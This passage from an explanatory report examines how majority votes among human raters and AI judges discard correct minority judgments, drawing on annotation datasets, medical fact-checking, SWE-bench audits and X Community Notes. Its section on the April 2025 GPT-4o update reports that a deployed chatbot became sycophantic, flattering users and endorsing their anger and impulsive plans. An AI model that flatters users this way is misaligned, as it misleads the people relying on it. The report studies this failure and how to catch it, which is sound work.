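This loss differs from suppressing a correct fact-check, because a user who gets the winning answer still gets an acceptable one. The harm arises if the chatbot repeatedly gives everyone the same kind of answer and one group's preferred kind rarely wins. The study was too small to show how often that happens in Malaysia.

### Telling noise from principle

Raters often disagree about which answer is better, not only about how much better it is. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators favoured opposite answers in about 39% of comparisons in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after excluding comparisons where nobody had more than a slight preference. A developer who wants to keep principled dissent but remove mistakes has to tell them apart, which is hard with only a few ratings per item.

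*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on almost half of the posts. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

The annotators had also marked the words that led to their decisions. When two people disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, they had usually marked many of the same words, and some had marked exactly the same ones. This suggests many of them understood the post in the same way but had different standards for what counts as hate. It doesn't rule out carelessness, because someone can mark the right words and still pick the wrong label.

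Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers. The one trained on majority labels matched the majority on 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. Soft labels made almost no difference to either figure, and a model with a separate output for each annotator did worse on disputed posts, at 55%. This is a harsh test because it scores every model against the majority label. On a two-to-one split, one of the original three annotators, picked at random, would match that label only 67% of the time. Soft labels did lower the model's average confidence when it was wrong about hate and offence, from 0.71 to 0.65.

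Three raters per post are too few to show whether a dissenter made a mistake or sincerely disagreed. Suppose everyone would call a post hateful on reflection, but each person picks the wrong label 20% of the time. Three raters will then split two to one 48% of the time. They would split just as often if nobody made mistakes but 20% of people sincerely considered the post merely offensive. Adding more raters would not separate the two explanations, because the votes would have the same distribution in both cases, however many people voted.

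Asking the same people again would help distinguish random slips from principled dissent. If the dissent is due to random slips, each person will have a 32% chance of giving a different answer the second time, but if it is due to principle, their answers will stay the same.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such changes in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, they found 44 cases in which one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored an exchange of "Hello" and the chatbot's greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real opinion and classed another 14 as opinions that people formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54, and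 such a reply can seem balanced at one time and evasive at another.

The 44 cases were selected because their scores differed, so they can't be used to estimate how common empty ratings are. Among all pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, the two scores were at least 15 points apart in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful prompts. One PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

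Removing the less consistent PluriHarms raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 will look consistent, so the filter may favour harsh raters over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

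Comparing raters with their own earlier answers is fairer to a correct minority than comparing them with the majority. An annotator who catches invented court cases every time would pass a consistency check, even if most of their colleagues miss them. However, an annotator who makes the same mistake every time would also pass.

Raters also disagree for reasons that repeating a question would not reveal. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. But agreement was also low among women, among men and within each political camp, so group membership explains only part of the variation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that a person's ratings also shift during a session. Averaging would not remove such a shift if it affected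 many labels in the same direction.

### Factual errors that most raters miss

When the question is factual, an outside check can show whether the dissenters were right. Cecil and Freedman (*Beyond Majority Vote*, 2026) collected 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers looked for errors in each section of a response. The raters unanimously flagged only six of the 1,741 sections that made a claim as wrong and disagreed about 402.

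The team sent medical experts the disputed sections, some that annotators had passed but GPT-5 had flagged, and a few where annotators had missed a deliberately planted error. The experts found errors in 692 of the 834 sections they examined. An individual annotator had found only 21% of the errors (a suppression rate of 79%), but 87% of the annotator's flags were correct (a pollution rate of 13%), measured against the experts' decisions. Requiring unanimity would have caught six of roughly 700 errors, a suppression rate of about 99%.

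A majority vote would have done little better, as in the earlier example of five annotators and an invented court case. If three annotators each have an independent 21% chance of reporting a given error, a majority will report it only 11% of the time, while at least one will report it 51% of the time.

Labels based on agreement also hid how useful GPT-5 was at detecting errors. Only 2% of its flags counted as correct on sections where all the annotators agreed, compared with 90% after the medical experts had settled the disputed sections.

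The annotators also rated each response as a whole, as RLHF raters usually do, and these ratings hid many errors. Most of the longer responses with the highest possible accuracy rating contained at least one section with an error. A developer who collects only one score per answer would have no disagreement to investigate in these cases, because the annotators were content with the answer overall.

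The experts' decisions are a weaker standard than a biopsy, partly because the experts saw the comments of the annotators and GPT-5 before making them. They had identified an error in 65% of cases before reading any comments, and in another 20% only afterwards. When two experts examined the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time. Some of the errors were minor or concerned citations, which the original annotators did not have to check. A separate group of professional fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence, was more sceptical and confirmed 75% of the annotators' flags, but it also concluded that individual annotators had missed about four in five errors.

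Other datasets have similar gaps. Cecil and Freedman had medical experts check 65 sections of MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and mental health. The dataset listed these sections as correct, but GPT-5 had flagged them. The experts found errors in 51, though some were errors that the dataset's creators had not meant to record. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that annotators had labelled as consistent with their source texts and found inconsistencies in 128.

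One annotator's report of a factual error is therefore much more reliable than a lone radiologist's flag in Norway, which was right at most 2.9% of the time. In Cecil and Freedman's data, most flags were right, even though nearly all were disputed. Even if half of the experts' confirmations were given only because they trusted a persuasive comment, a developer who checked every flag would find a real error more than 40% of the time.

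## Testers and AI judges who see a fault that most others miss

A medical expert can check a disputed claim about cystic fibrosis against published research. A complaint about how a whole chatbot behaves is harder to check, especially if it comes just before release and the other test results look good. OpenAI received such a complaint in April 2025 and released the model anyway.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

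On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The table summarises what the company knew before the release, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

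| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who got the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Long hands-on sessions with the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because the release process did not include one | None |

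OpenAI considered holding back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

Those signals were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company's A/B tests also use these ratings. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and that model will then score well in tests based on the same ratings.

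*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a somewhat different account of the testers' warning. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. The difference matters because a company can test for a fault that someone has named, but it has little to look for when testers report only a vague unease.

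Complaints began as soon as the update was released. By 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw it, and a full rollback started the next day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late-March version it restored was also sycophantic, so that version had probably passed the same checks.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published that week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to let more users test models before release. More users alone might not have helped, since the A/B testers liked the update. In the fuller account, OpenAI addressed the overruled warning directly by promising to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on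 testing, and offer an optional early trial to users willing to give direct feedback.

The case shows that a few experienced testers can notice a serious fault that test sets and user ratings miss, but it doesn't show how often such warnings are right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it has not said how many of the others also felt off to testers. If testers had said the same about four harmless updates, a rule that let them block a launch would have stopped four good releases along with the bad one. The public knows about this warning because the launch failed, and a company has little reason to report its testers' doubts about a launch that turned out well.

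### Panels of AI judges that seldom object

AI judges can produce enough verdicts to measure how often a minority is right. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled almost 6,000 comments, all those from six of the models, and found that 7.6% were invalid because the advice was wrong or referred to code that did not exist.

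Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid comments but less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%), but it also accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%).

A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and kept 95.5% of the valid ones. If a correct judgment means spotting an invalid comment, the veto lowered the suppression rate from 81% to 69%.

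At those rates, the rule would reject about 140 of the 453 invalid comments and about 250 of the 5,520 valid ones, so about 64% of its vetoes would still be wrong.

The team chose four votes because that number gave the best estimates of how often each model's comments were valid. The largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. But an estimate can be accurate because mistakes cancel out. The veto misses about 313 invalid comments and wrongly rejects about 250 valid ones, so it overstates the share of valid comments by only about one percentage point. The estimate is good enough for a developer comparing models, but it is of little use to a teacher who wants the invalid comments removed.

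Letting any single judge veto a comment would catch far more of the invalid ones, because at least one judge recognised 74% of them. Every judge missed the other 26%, so no voting rule could catch those. A single-judge veto could also reject up to about 42% of the valid comments, since all 14 judges accepted only about 58% of them. The true figure is lower if some of the judges gave no readable verdict instead of objecting.

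Missing or unusable verdicts, which at first made up 9.7% of the total, also affect the choice of rule. The majority rule required eight "valid" votes, so each missing verdict counted against the comment, and the rule's largest error was 14.8 points until the team repaired most of the gaps. The veto counts only explicit objections, so missing verdicts hardly affected it.

The judges date from 2025 or earlier and worked on a single task, so newer models may object more readily.

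### Judges that make the same mistakes

A panel's size says little about its reliability if its members tend to be wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

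effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets of the same kind, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A developer needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best, but using the same examples to weight each judge's vote by its accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

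Because the answer key was a majority vote, a judge that agreed with a sensible human minority counted as wrong. This cannot explain the whole result, since the panel was worth just 2.0 votes on a test of chatbot answers whose key did not depend on a vote.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Unanimous answers from independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Reviewing every item with a dissenting vote would therefore have covered about 90% of the panel's errors, but it would have meant reviewing 68% of the items.

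*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a jury of three language models never beat the most accurate individual judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make mistakes that are more alike, so replacing weak judges with better ones may not make a panel more independent.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of the lone correct answers may be luck, so the vote may discard less knowledge than the 98.4% figure suggests. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing independently would be right 98.7% of the time.

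Asking one judge repeatedly has a similar limit. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a judge that checked whether coding agents had met requirements. On 19.8% of the requirements, it was wrong more often than right. For these, a single vote was correct 10.5% of the time, and a majority of seven votes only 2.4%. This is the reverse case of Condorcet's theorem, in which adding votes makes the majority less accurate because each vote is more likely to be wrong than right, as with the group B raters in the first worked example.

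### Rules under which one objection is enough

Some developers let a single judge block an output. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested panels of up to six models that reviewed AI-written database queries and accepted a query only if every member called it correct. They found that small panels of strong models could reduce wrong acceptances while still passing many good queries, but the choice of members mattered a lot. This strictness is tolerable because blocked queries go to a human reviewer, so a good one is only delayed.

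In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), three AI judges labelled each point in an answer to a legal question. If any judge gave a point the most serious label, "incorrect", that label stood. The majority decided everything else. This rule did best of the four tested, which included a plain majority vote.

OpenAI also let a single human annotator rule out a task when it cleaned up SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real software bugs and hidden tests check the fixes. Some bug descriptions were too vague, and some tests rejected correct fixes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three software developers separately rated the severity of such problems in each task from 0 to 3, and OpenAI removed the task if the highest rating was 2 or 3.

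The rule removed 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks reviewed. OpenAI acknowledged that the rule was probably overzealous but accepted this to be more confident in the tasks it kept. Discarding a good task does little harm when plenty are left, but here only about 540 remained, and OpenAI wanted 500. The share of hard tasks, which annotators estimated would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, also fell from about 22% of the original set to under 10% of the final one. Some of the hard tasks were impossible as written, but the rule probably removed some sound ones too.

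Even so, many flawed tasks got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that a strong model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and a separate team rechecked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned.

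The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that models keep failing are more likely to have faulty tests. The research group Epoch AI described the benchmark's overall error rate as relatively low, but the 82 flawed tasks are already 16% of the 500, and the audit did not cover every task. Even if all of the roughly 1,160 removed tasks were flawed, the three developers together missed at least 6.6% of the flawed tasks. If only half were flawed, they missed at least 12%. A single-objection rule still depends on someone noticing the fault, and a test that requires a name the task never mentions may be easier to notice after several correct solutions have failed it.

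In a later audit of a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI treated objections as a reason to investigate. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks. A researcher working with AI agents then confirmed that 200 were broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. Depending on the review, 70% to 87% of the flags were right. The reviewers examined only flagged tasks, so the audit does not show how many broken ones the filter missed.

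### When a lone flag deserves a check

Suppose five raters independently check 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are faulty. Each rater has a 40% chance of catching a given fault. The table shows how many outputs get each number of flags if each rater flags 5% of sound outputs, and if each flags 0.5%.

| Flags | Faulty outputs | Sound outputs (5% false alarms) | Share faulty | Sound outputs (0.5% false alarms) | Share faulty |
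|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 7,583 | 0.2% | 9,557 | 0.2% |
| One | 52 | 1,996 | 2.5% | 240 | 18% |
| Two | 69 | 210 | 25% | 2 | 97% |
| Three or more | 63 | 11 | 85% | under 1 | over 99% |

A majority vote acts only on outputs with three or more flags, so it misses 137 of the 200 faulty ones, a suppression rate of 68%. About half of those 137 have two flags. Even with the higher rate of false alarms, one in four outputs with two flags is faulty.

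If 2% of outputs are faulty, finding one fault among outputs with a single flag takes about 40 checks when the false-alarm rate is 5%, but fewer than six when it is 0.5%. Checking these outputs is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than 40 times as much harm as a check costs at the 5% rate, or six times as much at the 0.5% rate. If 20% of outputs were faulty, a single flag would be right 24% of the time even at the 5% rate.

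A lone flag is such weak evidence at 5% false alarms because the other four raters said nothing. The odds that the output is faulty are

(0.02 / 0.98) × (0.4 / 0.05) × (0.6 / 0.95)⁴ = 0.026.

The flag multiplies the odds that the fault is real by eight, and each rater who doesn't flag it reduces them by about a third. This assumes that the four silent raters judge independently. If they always vote alike, as closely related AI judges nearly do, they should count as one rater. The chance that the lone flag is right then rises from 2.5% to 9%, or from 18% to 50% with the lower rate of false alarms. A developer who treats correlated judges as independent will therefore dismiss too many lone objections.

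Measured rates vary by task. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested one AI judge on records of agents' work, sampling its verdict on each record three times. Flagging a record if any sample flagged it raised the judge's catch rate for one kind of fault to 36%, with false alarms at 2%. If one record in 20 were faulty, the share of correct flags would fall from 82% to 70%, which many developers would accept.

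A developer can also have each objection checked before it counts. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), one AI component searched mathematical solutions for possible errors, and another decided whether each proposed error was real and serious. One confirmed error was enough to reject a solution. With each method limited to rejecting at most 5% of the valid solutions to a set of competition problems, this method rejected 70.4% of the invalid ones, while voting by the same model rejected 38.4%. Across several benchmarks and two models, it left human experts an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions to review.

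Nie and colleagues set the rejection thresholds using problems with known answers, so a developer would need some labelled examples to do the same. The method works because judging a specific error is easier than judging a whole solution. On research-level problems, the same model's AUC was 0.90 when it judged proposed errors and 0.68 when it judged entire solutions. The GPT-4o testers said that the model felt off, but they did not identify an error that anyone could check in this way. Still, spending a few days finding out what they meant would have been a small burden for OpenAI compared with a faulty release to 500 million people.

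## Methods for keeping correct minority ratings

To learn how many sound objections its rule discards, a company has to check a random sample of the judgments that never took effect. Following up one complaint, as OpenAI could have done with its testers, isn't enough.

### An audit of the unresolved items

Suppose raters have voted on 11,000 proposed corrections to AI answers. The rule passes 1,000 of them, and 950 of those are right. The other 10,000 stay unresolved. Experts judge a random 400 of the unresolved corrections and find that 120 (30%) are right, which implies about 3,000 correct ones among the 10,000, plus or minus 450. The suppression rate is

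3,000 / (3,000 + 950) = 76%,

or between 73% and 78% after allowing for sampling error. The rule is 95% accurate in what it shows, yet it discards about three quarters of what is correct.

The sample can be small. If experts judged only 100 corrections and again found 30% right, the suppression rate would lie between 69% and 80%, which is precise enough to show that the loss is serious. But the sample has to be random, unlike the posts in the election counts of missing notes on X.

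An operator can learn more by sampling contested items separately from items with too few ratings, because extra raters help mainly with the latter. The experts should also judge both whether each item is accurate and whether it would help a reader. Otherwise the audit will count true but irrelevant corrections as losses.

Mistakes by the experts matter most when few unresolved items are right. Suppose they misjudge 10% of right items and 10% of wrong ones. If they call 30% of the sample right, the true share is 25%, and correcting for their mistakes lowers the suppression rate from 76% to 72%. If they call only 12% right, the true share is 2.5%, because most of the items they called right are actually wrong, and the correction lowers the suppression rate from 56% to 21%. An operator who finds a low share should therefore have someone recheck the items that the experts called right.

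### Who can serve as the standard

Some items can be checked against a record, such as a county's vote count or a database of court cases. Others need trained experts, who should judge before they see how the raters voted. Experts also disagree, as Cecil and Freedman's did, so auditors should give some items to two experts and report how often their verdicts differ.

Experts are least persuasive on the topics where an audit matters most. If raters on X split over trust in institutions as well as politics, one side will see a panel from universities and health agencies as a party to the dispute. A politically balanced group of ordinary people is an alternative. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods* reports that such groups rate the quality of news sources much as fact-checkers do, and Laprevotte cites research in which small balanced crowds were as accurate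 as professional fact-checkers. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) reports that looking at evidence also reduces partisan bias.

If half of a balanced crowd refuses to believe a vote count, the crowd will repeat the error that the audit is meant to find. It works better as a check on the experts. An operator can give the crowd and the experts the same 400 items and the same evidence, and publish the reasons wherever they disagree.

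### The surprisingly popular answer

Someone who knows an uncommon fact often knows that it is uncommon, but a vote count doesn't use this knowledge. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that does. Each person answers a question and predicts how other people will answer, and the method picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

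Most people think that Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles, but it is west. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, use this as an illustration. Suppose 30% of people know the right answer and predict, on average, that 15% will give it. The other 70% predict that 10% will. The average prediction for "west" is

0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%.

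The actual share is 30%, so "west" wins even though 70% voted for "east".

Prelec and colleagues use another question, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, to explain why this should work. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People who know these rates but not the answer will predict a share of yes votes between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, lower than predicted, so the method picks "no". Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, because people who said yes were about as sure as those who said no.

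Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. In the questions on art prices, when a painting was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, while a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that most paintings are cheap, and the majority vote counted that shared assumption once for each person. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

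Rutchick and colleagues tested the method on predictions of sports results and elections. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| American football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| American football, best scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 2018 American elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 2018 American elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
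| 2018 American elections, best scorers on a knowledge test | 79.5% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, well-informed fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The differences are small, and the largest gain is three or four election races. But the method did better than the majority in every group that had shown its knowledge on a test, and worse among people who had only called themselves experts.

The gains can be larger when people rank several items. For *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) collected 12,384 responses from 1,152 paid online workers, who ranked or picked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. Most also predicted what others would choose. The researchers reconstructed a full ranking from the responses and scored its agreement with the true one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the format with the largest gains, adding the predictions raised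 the score from 0.41 to 0.92 under one standard voting rule and from 0.08 to 0.85 under another. The researchers suggest using such data to train reward models, but they did not test this.

### Where the method breaks down

A typical annotation panel is too small for the method to work well. Suppose 2% of chatbot answers cite a nonexistent court case, each rater has a 30% chance of noticing it, and each wrongly flags 5% of sound answers. Raters who know these rates will predict that about 5.5% of the panel will flag any given answer. In a panel of five, one flag is 20%. Every lone flag is therefore surprisingly popular, whether right or wrong, so one objection is always enough to overrule the rest of the panel.

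With 100 raters, the method would catch almost every invented case, but it would also reject the roughly 38% of sound answers that get six or more mistaken flags by chance. Requiring at least 15 flags would separate sound answers from those with invented cases almost perfectly, but few developers can pay 100 people to rate one answer.

The method also depends on a gap between the actual vote and the vote raters predict, and that gap is small in a familiar political dispute. If raters expect one camp to support a correction and the other to reject it, their predictions will be close to the actual vote, and small errors in those predictions will determine the winner. Prelec and colleagues found a similar problem with general knowledge questions, where people predicted a nearly even split on 81% of the questions and the method had little room to improve on the majority.

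People can also manipulate the result. A partisan who falsely predicts little support for a favoured answer makes its actual support look more surprising. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that rewards accurate predictions and also pays for each answer according to

log (actual share / predicted share).

With simple averages of the predictions in the Reno example, "west" earns log(0.30 / 0.115) = 0.96 and "east" earns log(0.70 / 0.885) = −0.23, so the informed minority earns more than the majority. When panels are large enough, this payment could usefully replace X's reward for matching the verdict.

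### Language models as the crowd

*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* had four language models judge 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular method and several variants of the truth serum were each about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, although the truth-serum variants gave better estimates of how likely an answer was to be right.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the surprisingly popular method corrects a crowd that shares a predictable bias. Capable models usually have less of that bias, they argue, so discounting popular answers discards good votes. In their simulation, four independent raters with accuracies from 60% to 90% chose between two options. The majority answer was right 85.1% of the time, and the surprisingly popular answer was right 79.9% of the time.

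Their alternative, which partly reverses the correction, reached 90.5%. The gain was smaller with real models from 2024. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.3%, or to 73.7% when the team used patterns of agreement to estimate each model's accuracy and weighted its vote based on that estimate. On multiple-choice questions where at least two of four models gave the same wrong answer, the majority was right 17.2% of the time and the weighted vote 24.8%.

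More votes don't solve this problem either. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling models did not consistently improve truthfulness across five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. When the models have all learned the same falsehood, a voting rule can't recover the correct answer because no minority holds it.

The truth serum has been more useful for training a model to keep its answer under pressure. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) sampled several answers to each true-or-false question from one model while a simulated user pressed for a particular answer. With each answer, the model also predicted how the other samples would answer, and the truth serum supplied the training reward. The share of answers the model changed under pressure fell from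 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Because the training didn't use the correct answers, it can help a model keep to a fact it has already learned but can't teach it a new one.

### Giving more weight to predictable raters

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose replacing X's practice of scoring raters by their agreement with the verdict. Their method first fits X's usual model and calculates each rating's residual, the part that leniency, viewpoint and the note's helpfulness don't explain. It then averages each rater's squared residuals to get a variance for that rater, and fits the model again with each rating weighted by 1 / the rater's variance.

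A rater whose ratings usually differ from the prediction by 0.1 has a variance of 0.01 and a weight of 100, the inverse of the variance. A rater whose ratings usually differ by 0.4 has a variance of 0.16 and a weight of 6.25, so the first rater counts 16 times as much. Raters in the minority can keep their full weight however often they disagree with the majority, provided they do so predictably.

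The team tested the method on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024. Its mean error in predicting the following week's ratings was 5.73% lower than the standard model's, and its median error was 27.99% lower. They argue that better predictions would let X publish notes sooner, and cite research in which a note attached within 12 hours reduced reposts by about 50%, compared with less than 10% for a note attached after 48 hours. They did not test whether the method speeds up publication.

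Predictable ratings are also not always correct. A partisan who reliably approves one camp's notes gets a high weight because their ratings are easy to predict, while a rater who notices faults that most others miss is harder to predict and gets a lower one. Suppose this second rater's ratings differ from the prediction by 0.1 on nine notes in ten, and by 0.8 on the tenth, where everyone else has overlooked an error. The variance is 0.073 and the weight is about 14, a seventh of what it would be if the rater had overlooked the errors too.

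The method therefore protects people with a minority viewpoint better than people with a minority observation. An operator could better protect the second group by checking a sample of each rater's largest residuals and leaving out those where the rater was right. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that their weights give the most precise estimates of this kind when everyone rates honestly, but they leave open whether the weights would make people rate more honestly.

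### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's proposal targets notes that X withholds because they have too few ratings for its formula. It uses eight measures to compare a new note with notes that X has already published. Four of these apply to each camp separately: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the political centre.

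The rule publishes a note only if its evidence is at least as good on all eight measures as that of five published notes. The note must also have minimum support equal to about eight typical ratings, and no rejected note may equal or beat it on all eight measures. Finally, it must still qualify after one strongly negative rating is added. This last test removes more than half of the notes that reach it.

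Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026:

| | X's own system | Precedent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notes published | 91,670 | 105,019 |
| Published by this system only | 22,596 | 35,945 |
| Helpful share for those notes | 0.865 | 0.858 |
| Median share of "not helpful" ratings on those notes | 15.0% | 6.4% |

Running the precedent rule alongside X's system would have published 39% more notes. When both published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier. X later rated only 31 of the 35,945 additional notes "not helpful".

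The helpful share is based on ratings from people to whom X showed notes at random, which avoids bias from people who seek out notes to argue about. The additions were about as good as the notes that only X published, but worse than X's published notes overall (0.908). Lowering X's intercept threshold from 0.40 to 0.31 would have added about as many notes, with a helpful share of 0.838. The precedent rule is therefore a somewhat better way to publish more notes than lowering the threshold, but a looser version of X's scorer for lightly rated notes chose slightly better additions where it and the precedent rule differed.

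However, random raters still give opinions. If half of them refuse to believe a vote count, an accurate note about it will get a poor grade. The last row of the table also suggests that the rule does little for contested notes, because the notes it added met less opposition than those it would have left out. It mainly helps notes that most raters liked but too few people rated.

The rule also makes it easier for coordinated accounts to get notes published on X, though harder for a single account to take them down. In simulated attacks on the combined system, one established account could take down 5.6% of the published notes it targeted, compared with 24.4% under X's main scorer alone. But five accounts acting together could get 17.7% of the pending notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%. A stricter version of the rule reduces the 17.7% to 11.9%, but adds only about 20,000 notes.

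### Reward models that keep the split

A reward model can predict how many people would give an answer each score, instead of predicting only the average score. Suppose five people score one chatbot answer 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, and another answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2. Both average 2.8. A model that keeps the distribution shows that two people saw something seriously wrong with the first answer, so the developer can have it checked before training on it.

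Small panels give only a rough estimate of how opinion is split. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains AI raters to match the share of people who prefer each answer, gives the variance of an estimate from m labels as p(1 − p) / m, where p is the true share. If 60% of people prefer an answer, the typical error is 22 percentage points with five raters and 5 points with 100. A reward model can combine evidence from many similar answers, but this will work poorly for an unusual fault that appears only once or twice.

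The average can also hide who disagrees. A 60% preference may mean that everyone is unsure, or that six people in ten always choose one answer and the other four always choose the second. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) tests whether a model can recover the separate beliefs behind an average like this, including one held by only 10% of simulated raters. Sorting raters by a known label, such as photographic experience, may not be enough to separate their beliefs, because people with the same label can judge photos by different rules.

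Even a perfect distribution of ratings doesn't show which side is right. Reinforcement learning needs one reward for each answer, so the developer has to turn the distribution back into a number. If that number is the average, the minority gains little influence. The distribution is useful because the developer can act on the disagreement before that step, by checking the facts or asking more people.

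### Choosing whose views count

Jury learning makes the choice of raters explicit. In a 2022 paper that Coyne discusses, Gordon and colleagues trained a system to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item. The developer then chooses which people or groups make up the jury that determines the label, and in what proportion.

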